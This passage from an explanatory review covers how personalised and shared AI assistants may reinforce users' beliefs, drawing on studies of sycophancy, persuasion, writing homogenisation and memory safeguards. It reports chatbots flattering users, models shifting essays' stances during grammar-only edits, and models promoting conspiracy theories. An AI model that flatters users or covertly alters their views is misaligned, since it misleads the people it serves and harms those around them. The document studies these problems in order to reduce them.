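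On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. In one run, the average started close to the middle, at 0.5, and ended at about 0.9. Averaging alone cannot produce that movement, so the way GPT-4.1 Nano summarised or revised opinions must have pushed the group. Unlike real people, the simulated people had no source of new evidence. All 100 consulted the same authority, so the simulation did not test a separate echo chamber for each person.

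Qiu and colleagues analysed real chatbot use in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 167,062 people over a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. They gave a lower diversity score when two randomly chosen concepts tended to be more closely related. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

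Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend in diversity turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, diversity was lower on all six measures after more updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they do not know what caused the drops. Users may have started using the chatbot for different tasks. A narrower range of subjects also does not imply a narrower range of opinions, because people can disagree completely about one subject. The researchers did not have OpenAI's training data, so they could not trace any view from users into a new version of the chatbot and back to users.

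### What news rankings add

Recommender systems personalise the news, videos or posts that each person sees. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site that ranks popular articles higher. Each reader sees ten articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from the extreme left (−2) to the extreme right (+2), and clicks on one.

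Two settings control the ranking. Engagement reward sets how many extra points an article gains when a reader also likes or shares it. Personalisation sets how much a reader's choice counts for readers with different politics. Without it, everyone sees the same list, while full personalisation gives left, centre and right separate lists based only on their own group's choices.

The researchers first measured how 432 Americans behaved with lists of articles in random order. Moving an article up one place made it about 9% more likely to get a click. Readers also showed *selective exposure*, a preference for material that fits their views. Centrists chose centrist articles about twice as often as chance would predict, and people at the extremes chose articles from their own position about 1.5 times as often. Readers at the extremes liked or shared about half of what they read, compared with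 30–40% for everyone else.

Simulations using these figures measured extremism and polarisation. *Extremism* is how far the articles people click on are from the centre, on average. *Polarisation* is the gap between the average positions of the articles chosen by right-leaning and left-leaning readers. Both measures rose with more personalisation and with a larger engagement reward, and were highest when personalisation and the reward were at full strength. Personalisation alone produced more polarisation than the engagement reward alone, and at least as much extremism.

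An experiment with 1,534 new participants compared one shared list ranked by clicks with fully personalised lists that gave heavy weight to likes and shares. The table shows the average position of each kind of article, where 1 is the top of the list.

| Article's position | Shared list | Personalised: left | Personalised: centre | Personalised: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
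| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

With the personalised lists, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. The experiment changed both settings together, so only the simulations separate their effects. The experiment measured clicks, and D'Ignazi and colleagues do not claim that anyone's opinions changed.

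People may also become isolated among like-minded others before society visibly splits. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated a social network of 500 people who move towards opinions close to their own and sometimes unfollow people they disagree with. When the network recommended posts that matched a user's opinion, individuals ended up among like-minded people sooner than when it recommended accounts with shared connections. The population as a whole polarised later but ended up more polarised. If chatbots worked the same way, a survey of average opinion could look normal while many users were already hearing mostly their own views.

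Chatbots differ from these systems in ways that limit the comparison. An assistant usually writes one answer, so there is no ranked list in which popular articles can rise. In the news experiment, the readers with the strongest views changed what moderates on their own side saw. A memory that holds only Ana's notes cannot have this effect, because nobody else's behaviour affects her answers. A shared model trained with personas could, because it applies what it learned from active users to anyone whose summary looks similar.

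Other differences might make chatbots more influential. Gârbacea points out that a language model also analyses and summarises information for its user, whereas a recommender mostly decides what the user finds. A reader of a news list can see which outlet an article comes from and that other articles exist, but a slanted answer may show neither. Qiu and colleagues note that reviews have reached no firm conclusion about whether recommenders create echo chambers. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite field studies from the 2020 American election in which changes to social media feeds altered what people saw but had little short-term effect on their attitudes.

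### How shared models make writing more alike

The collective loop requires shared models to give similar answers to everyone, and there is better evidence for this. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, collected 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 debates in *The New York Times*, then gave the same questions to models from five companies. Among the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for basic hygiene but against the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious ritual or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

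On questions with two clear sides, the models also took a strong stance less often than the human writers did, in 63.4% of essays compared with 76.1%. Even when asked for several varied essays, a typical model made only about half of the human arguments, and many of the arguments it added matched nothing the human writers had said.

The researchers personalised the essays by giving each model one writer's main argument, biography and tone, and asking it to write from that person's point of view. This made the supporting reasons only somewhat more varied. An assistant that knows Ana's opinion could therefore repeat it to her with the same reasons it gives everyone else who holds it, which would combine the echo chamber around one user with the one around all users.

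Kim and colleagues found that evaluators based on human preferences favoured both common arguments and essays written by models. Training on these evaluators' scores could make models' arguments more alike with each round. But models from five companies already make similar arguments, although the companies use different ratings, so the ratings of any one company's users cannot explain the whole effect. The models may have learned the same common arguments from similar text.

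People who write with these models also start to write more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments. Padmakumar and He found that essays written with a model trained to follow instructions varied less across authors. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike. Individuals benefited in the last two experiments, so they had little personal reason to avoid the tool.

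For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a model. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Gârbacea cites this as a sign that training on aggregated preferences suppresses differences of opinion.

The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but the participants decided how much to use it, and people with no firm view may have been more willing to let it write. Each participant also wrote only one essay, and a neutral essay does not mean the writer's opinion has become neutral.

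A second test avoided this problem by giving the same essays to human and machine editors. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using an expert's comments. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions. The models made larger changes that all moved the essays in a similar direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the drawbacks still outweighed the benefits. After a grammar edit, the essay said that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

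The collective loop can therefore continue without changing anyone's mind. If a student submits the edited essay, a view they never held enters the public record under their name, and a developer who later trains on public text will count it as a human opinion. This already happens in science. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis that found models had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews at a major AI conference in 2026. These reviews gave scores a point higher on average and focused less on a paper's clarity and significance.

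### What one agreeable conversation does

The personal loop strengthens a belief only if an answer that agrees with the user makes them surer of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version endorsed what the participant had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved.

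| Outcome after the conversation | Agreeable chatbot compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | about 25% higher (1.04 points on a 7-point scale) |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the conflict | about 10% lower (0.49 points) |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | 13% higher |

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict where others had judged them to be wrong. The effects were larger, and belief in being right was 43–62% higher while willingness to repair the conflict was 21–28% lower. In their messages to the other person, 50% of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

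These results fit the personal loop closely, because the chatbot supported views people already held about their own lives. Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as fair, honest or objective, although it mostly repeated their side of the story. Users in Qiu and colleagues' model make the same mistake when they treat an echo as independent evidence. In one experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. Neither a warmer tone nor a label attributing the answer to an AI significantly changed the effect.

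However, the experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral answers as mild approval, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people less sure. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after one conversation. They did not observe whether people later apologised, or whether the chatbot's memory of the first conversation made its next answer more agreeable.

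### Experiments that push people towards a new view

In most experiments on opinionated chatbots, the AI argues for a position chosen by the researchers. These experiments show how far a chatbot can change someone's views, but reinforcing existing views works differently because people have little reason to resist what they already believe.

In the longest of these experiments, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, these participants' attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude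 that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, since users don't have to sit through a debate with a chatbot.

This finding matters mainly for the collective loop, where a shared model's slant would reach people through ordinary use. At the same rate, the shift would reach about 6.5 points in a year, but eight weeks is too short to tell whether it would continue. The experiment also does not show what eight weeks of agreement would do, because the chatbot opposed each person's view. People may rarely discuss an economic policy in everyday chats, whereas someone like Ana might ask about her manager every day.

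A model's default slant may have even less influence within a single conversation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models simply giving information had no detectable effect on people's views, despite the models' natural political leanings, while models told to argue for a side did change people's views. This is evidence that a shared model does not quickly convert its users to its politics, but it does not rule out slower effects, or effects on subjects where people have no prior opinion.

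Changes in opinion from an openly persuasive conversation can last long enough to influence later feedback. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers prompted models to argue for set positions on British political issues, and 36–42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. These changes do not seem permanent, though. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise or lower belief substantially, but a later correction reversed the increase. This is evidence against the strongest form of the lock-in hypothesis, in which false beliefs are very hard to correct.

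In the same experiment, participants rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and reported more trust in AI afterwards. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the less accurate chatbot. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theory, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote it.

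People also resist a chatbot that they think favors the opposing political party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and participants argued back more. In Qiu and colleagues' terms, the warning lowered h. Users may be much less suspicious of a chatbot that agrees with them, so suspicion probably protects them better against a shared slant than against personal flattery.

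There is less evidence about whether AI reinforces political views. In studies by Robb Willer, described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, political messages written by AI strengthened the beliefs that people already held. The studies used single messages, so they did not test the effect of back-and-forth conversation or of a chatbot remembering a user's beliefs between conversations.

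Qiu and colleagues suggest testing the collective loop with a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users, and say that AI companies are well placed to run larger trials. A similar trial of the personal loop would switch memory on or off at random for several months. It would have to record how sure people are as well as which side they take, because a survey that asked only for their position would miss people who became more certain of an opinion they already held.

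## Combining a shared model with limited per-user adaptation

A developer can use a shared model for most of an assistant's behaviour and let a small part vary from person to person. The developer then has to decide how much to trust one person's feedback over everyone else's, and which parts of an answer may vary.

### How much weight one person's ratings deserve

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often Ana would approve of a warm answer. She has given only a few ratings, so an estimate based on them alone would be imprecise. The average over all users is precise, but it mostly reflects other people's preferences. *Partial pooling* combines the two estimates. Insurers use the same kind of calculation to set a premium for a group of customers with a short claims record.

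**estimate = k × own average + (1 − k) × population average**

**k = t² / (t² + s²/n)**

Here n is the number of ratings the user has given, s² is the noise (variance) of a single rating, and t² is the variance between users' true approval rates. The weight k rises as the user gives more ratings, and it rises faster when users differ a lot.

A t² of 0.04 means that people's true approval rates typically lie about 20 percentage points from the average. With that value and s² = 0.25, the largest possible for a yes-or-no rating, k is 0.39 after 4 ratings and 0.94 after 100. If Ana approved of all four warm answers she rated and the average user approves of 40%, the estimate for her is 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 0.4, or 63%. The developer would get the same result by adding 6.25 imaginary ratings, 40% of them positive, to her four real ones.

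| Ratings from the user | k | Typical error of the population average (points) | Typical error of the user's own average | Typical error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 20 | 50 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 20 | 25 | 15.6 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 20 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 20 | 5 | 4.9 |

After four ratings, other users' average rating still predicts Ana's taste better than her own average does, and a mixture of the two predicts it better than either alone.

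The same model also limits the influence of heavy raters on the population average. The most accurate estimate of that average weights each user by 1 / (t² + s²/n), which levels off as n grows. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, someone with 500 ratings would count 2.2 times as much as someone with five, instead of 100 times. The ten heavy raters would have 2.2% of the total weight instead of half, and support for style A would fall from 65% to 41%. Unlike a cap on ratings, this method discards no data, because all of a heavy rater's ratings still shape their own estimate.

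Partial pooling works well when users disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. Averaging their tastes satisfies neither. If half of all users approve of formal answers 90% of the time and the other half approve 10% of the time, t² is 0.16 and s² is 0.09, so k is already 0.64 after one rating. The estimate therefore moves quickly away from the 50% average, which describes neither group.

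But the formula corrects for chance, so it doesn't remove a user's consistent liking for flattery. If Ana approves of 100 flattering answers out of 100, mixing in the population average lowers her estimate only to 96%. A new user's estimate is the population average, so any preference for flattery in the pooled ratings affects new users before they have rated anything.

### Models that learn in two places

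Recent systems apply the same idea to a model's weights by training a shared part on everyone's data and a small part on each person's. TAP-PER (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, *Beyond Retrieval*, 2026) starts with Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on data from many users, and stores a prefix of eight vectors for each person, about 32,000 numbers. A shared network uses the person's past records to produce a second prefix suited to the current question, and a shared adapter adjusts the model to use both prefixes. Storing a separate adapter for each user would take about 130 times as much space.

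The researchers tested which parts of the system need updating as new feedback arrives. They trained it on the first half of each user's history, then added the rest in five batches. Users had an average of 443 past records for the first task, writing titles for a researcher's papers, and 56 for the second, tagging films as a particular user would. Updating only the user's prefix steadily improved the titles but helped much less with film tags. Updating both the prefix and the shared parts came within about one point of retraining the whole system from scratch on both tasks.

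Partial pooling would predict this, since a person with little data gains more from what the system learns about everyone. Because updating a prefix from only one or two examples could be unstable, the researchers suggest serving new users with the shared parts alone and training a prefix once there is enough reliable data. For people whose data was not used to train the personal components, the shared network raised film-tagging accuracy from 60.7% to 62.7%.

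TAP-PER also withstood random errors in the feedback. When the researchers corrupted 30% of the new feedback and updated only the prefixes, a measure of how closely the generated titles matched the real ones fell only from 0.476 to 0.468. Random errors partly cancel out, but a prefix could learn to flatter a user who always rewards praise. The tasks could not reveal such sycophancy because they measured how well the system imitated a person's past choices.

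In a separate project, Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COPE*, asked which kind of feedback should change which part of the system. They gave each of 256 simulated users ten personal vectors and used a small shared model, Qwen3-1.7B. After some answers, a user wrote a comment and gave a score. COPE uses this feedback in three ways:

| Training goal | What it uses | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
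| Predict what the user will write about an answer | The user's comments | The personal vectors |
| Predict the score the user will give | The user's scores | The personal vectors and the shared weights |
| Write answers that score higher | Real scores, or predicted ones when the user gave none | The shared weights |

With feedback on half of the answers, the average score rose from 2.36 to 4.69 out of 10. Using a written profile of each user instead gave 3.65, or 4.47 when the researchers trained the model to use the profile. When users' comments also changed the shared weights, the score fell to 4.18, probably because this disrupted the model's general abilities. When training for better answers also changed the personal vectors, the score fell to 4.45. Keeping each person's comments out of the shared weights therefore improved the answers in this experiment, and it also protects other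 users from those comments.

COPE multiplies the user's score by 1 if another model judges that the answer completes the task and by 0 if not, so a pleasing but incomplete answer scores 0. COPE's judge checks only completeness, but a developer could also use a judge that gives 0 to any answer endorsing a falsehood.

The predicted scores are a weak point because they ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the user about 73% of the time. If the model overestimates how much someone likes agreement, training on its own predictions will reinforce the mistake. The shared weights also learn how to respond to each kind of personal vector, so the model can learn to flatter one kind of user and be honest with another. A hybrid can therefore harm particular kinds of users in ways that general tests miss.

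### When other people's data helps

Learning from other users works only if those users differ enough from one another. Kang proves this for systems that combine shared features with each user's own coefficients. With enough diversity, total *regret*, the reward users lose when the system picks an answer that is not their favourite, stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, even if it simply acts on its current best estimates. Without that diversity, every method in a broad class has cases in which regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

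This works only if the weights users give the shared features vary enough, taken together, to expose any error in those features that could change someone's best answer. If everyone liked warmth and length in the same proportion, the developer could learn only the combined score from their choices, not which feature had earned the approval. If some users liked short, warm answers and others liked long, cool ones, the developer could separate the two features. The system could then interpret Ana's few ratings much more quickly.

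In Kang's simulation of ten users and ten features, regret built up early and almost stopped growing well before the end of the 400,000 rounds. The theory assumes that every user has a favourite answer that beats the others by a clear margin, and that the features can represent everyone's true preferences. It also measures regret by the user's own reward, so if Ana rewards flattery, a system that always flatters her has no regret.

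### Groups and organisations

A developer can also adapt a model to a group, such as a company or a profession. Partial pooling then uses the group's average instead of the population's. Suppose Ana's colleagues approve of warm answers 80% of the time and differ little from one another (t² = 0.01). Her four approvals out of four now give an estimate of 83% instead of 63%, based mostly on her colleagues' average.

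PROPER, a method from 2025, trains adapters in stages, first for the whole population, then for groups and finally for each user. TAP-PER's developers rebuilt PROPER and found that their own system did better on all six tasks, with 75.1% accuracy against 69.4% on film tags. A network that uses each person's history may make explicit groups less necessary, although TAP-PER's developers ran the comparison themselves.

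Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work whose code differs from the general pattern. Jackson and colleagues argue that their training method suits this because it learns from the real interactions of whichever population it serves. But smaller populations would slow it down. At the rate assumed earlier, measuring a 2% improvement clearly takes around 100,000 edits from each version. A company with 200 programmers who each receive 25 edits a day would need 20 working days to produce that many, whereas Cursor can release a new shared version every five hours.

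Each group's model would also need its own monitoring. A falling share of edits revealed that Composer was asking needless questions, but in one small company the same drop could look like chance or a change in the company's work. Heavy raters would also have more influence. If one person in a team of 20 supplies half of the feedback, the other 19 get a model that largely reflects that person's habits.

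### What should be allowed to vary

Gârbacea argues that models should learn individual preferences instead of averages. She appeals to Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. She accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply to RLHF and uses it to motivate a narrower claim, that no way of averaging preferences is neutral. The earlier example in which Borda count and a majority vote picked different winners supports that claim without the theorem.

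Gârbacea also points out that mismatches add up, so someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. If 60% of users are in the majority on each of these and the three are unrelated, a model that follows the majority suits only 22% of users on all three. She concludes that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making answers worse for anyone else.

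That is plausible for length or format but harder to defend when an answer affects other people. Participants who discussed a conflict with an agreeable chatbot became less willing to repair it, which leaves the other person worse off. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% from personalisation on LaMP, the benchmark that TAP-PER also used. LaMP's tasks mostly test whether a model can predict what a person would choose or write, so they provide little evidence about whether the person should have got that answer.

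Gârbacea answers several objections. One is that most people are already satisfied with shared models. She replies that satisfied users have nothing to compare their assistant with, and that averages hide the minority whom shared models serve badly. Another is that preferences are too unstable to learn from. She replies that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others rightly depend on the situation, so a system should treat the two kinds differently.

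The objection about shared standards is harder to answer. If each user's model behaves differently, regulators and researchers may be unable to audit the models or hold anyone accountable for them. Gârbacea proposes *bounded personalisation*, in which style and emphasis vary between users while commitments to accuracy, safety and ethics stay the same. An auditor could check this boundary without inspecting every user's data by asking the same factual question with many different profiles and comparing the answers. Current models would probably often fail this test, since most answers switched sides when Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a profile.

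Critics also argue that a system with a detailed profile of someone is inherently better at manipulating them. Gârbacea responds that giving everyone the majority's answer is manipulation too, because it makes people more alike. Both designs do influence people, but that doesn't make them equally dangerous. Everyone who uses a shared model can see and criticise its slant, whereas an argument tailored to one person's fears may reach only that person.

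Her boundary has three parts:

| Category | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for personalisation | Tone, length, format, language, level of expertise | Follow the user's preference |
| Needs safeguards | Questions of value, sensitive or emotional subjects, vulnerable people | Personalise openly, with user control and active limits on reinforcing harmful patterns |
| Must stay universal | Factual accuracy, safety information, content that harms others | Ignore the user's preference |

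Gârbacea wants public deliberation to set these limits, and wants even personalised systems to expose people to other views. She notes that many people would prefer not to live in a filter bubble, and that a system could learn this preference along with their others.

These categories are hard to apply because a single answer often falls into several of them. When Ana asks about her cover letter, the warmth of the reply may follow her taste, but the judgement that the letter is weak should not. The same stored fact can also be legitimate in one part of an answer and harmful in another. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is a cardiologist. That fact should make an explanation of a new guideline more technical, but should not lead the assistant to favour the doctor's preferred treatment when the patient's test results support another.

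### Keeping a profile out of answers that need correction

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers may need to summarise profiles differently, or withhold them when a question calls for correction. A *memory gate* is software that selects which stored information the model receives for each question.

Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, tested a memory gate on four small open models. A separate language model labels each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and the question as objective or personal. Fixed rules then keep the memory, drop it or rewrite it with a warning such as "This records a belief the user holds, not an established fact". If a label is unclear, the gate keeps the memory.

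On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 44.0% with the gate and 13.5% when the software dropped every memory. Part of that gap is inevitable, because some test questions can't be answered well without the user's information. On objective questions, the gate made all four models less sycophantic than they were with unfiltered memories, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of model and automated judge.

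The gate helped much less when a memory contradicted evidence the model had been given. Three of the models gave sycophantic answers to 96–100% of these questions without a safeguard and to at least 80% with the gate. The researchers could not show that choosing among memories worked better than attaching a warning to all of them. They also tried steering Llama away from sycophancy, and its sycophancy rate fell from 35.8% to 31.3%, but this could have been chance.

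Ning and colleagues found that memories can make answers worse even when there are no false or irrelevant ones to filter out. They collected test questions for which every retrieved memory was accurate and relevant. Adding these memories cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been right without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these wrong answers followed the memory.

Their alternative, MemAdapter, keeps the memories and limits what each may influence. It first generates different tasks in which a memory might come up and works out what the memory could justify in each. It then writes an instruction for the current question, which might allow the cardiologist's job to affect vocabulary but not the choice of treatment. The model then writes an answer and checks that each main point is based on a suitable source.

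The researchers compared MemAdapter with other safeguards on the stored-belief questions from PersistBench. They ran it with five kinds of memory software:

| Safeguard | Sycophancy failures, range across the five |
|---|---|
| None | 76.5–82.0% |
| Self-ReCheck, which filters out unnecessary memories | 75.0–79.0% |
| MemGate, which admits memories according to the question | 74.0–83.0% |
| MemAdapter | 51.0–58.5% |

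Self-ReCheck was much better at keeping memories out of unrelated subjects, usually reducing failures there by 10 points or more. This matches the earlier finding that irrelevant personal details are easier to remove than sycophancy. MemAdapter helped most with sycophancy but still failed on more than half of these deliberately difficult items. It also removed some useful personalisation. With GPT-5.6-sol, accuracy on questions whose answers should use personal information fell by 4 to 9 points with three kinds of memory software and rose by 1 to 3 points with the other two.

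A gate will also make mistakes in ordinary use, where few questions call for correction. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions do, and the gate correctly withholds memory for 90% of those but wrongly withholds it for 10% of the rest. It would protect 45 answers from sycophancy and make 95 others less personal. A developer who adjusted the gate to reduce those 95 errors would probably let more sycophantic answers through.

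Developers can also improve what goes into memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested what happens after a user states a mistaken belief and the assistant either supports or challenges it. With one memory system, Zep, challenging the belief reduced later sycophancy from 24.8% to 15.7% on moral questions and from 8.5% to 3.6% on science questions. Zep had apparently stored the assistant's objection as well as the user's claim. In every system tested, sycophancy fell sharply when the user admitted the mistake, but that would not help users who never do.

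### Finding a fault and undoing it

Safeguards will miss some faults, so it matters how soon someone notices them. If one affected user in 10,000 complains, a fault affecting all 500 million users of a shared model would lead to about 50,000 complaints. The same fault in the model's notes on one user would most likely lead to none, and that user may even like the result. Averages can also hide such faults. If answers to one user in 300 became sycophantic 30 percentage points more often, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 points. Faults in shared weights can be just as hard to detect when they affect only users who give certain clues.

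| Where the fault is | Who is likely to notice | How to undo it | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Many users, journalists, the developer's tests | Restore the previous version for everyone | Also removes improvements made since |
| One group's weights | Colleagues who compare answers | Restore that group's previous version | The developer has to monitor every group |
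| One user's notes | The user, if they look | Edit or delete the note | The user may agree with the note |
| One user's vectors or adapter | Possibly nobody | Reset or retrain them | Nobody can read them to find the mistake |

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o for all users within days because one set of weights had caused the problem. A developer can't correct millions of different memory notes with a single action, but it can switch off memory for everyone while it investigates.

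Gârbacea wants users to be able to view, correct, delete and reset what a system has learned about them, and to set preferences that override its guesses. These controls help people who disagree with their profile, but they do little for someone whose assistant keeps confirming a mistaken belief, because that person has no reason to correct the profile. She therefore also calls for independent audits and for teams that try to push personalised systems into harmful behaviour. TAP-PER's developers recommend regular audits across different groups of users and a setting for how strongly the system personalises.

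Combining the two designs also makes repairs more complicated. If a flattering model has written in Ana's notes that her business plan is exceptional, restoring the old weights leaves the note in place, and the restored model will receive it the next time she asks about the plan. Personal vectors depend on the shared weights they were trained with, so restoring an older model may mean restoring older vectors too and losing what the user has taught the system since. A developer can prepare by saving matching copies of the weights and vectors and by recording which version of the model wrote each note. It could then delete or recheck every note from the faulty period without waiting for each user to notice a problem.
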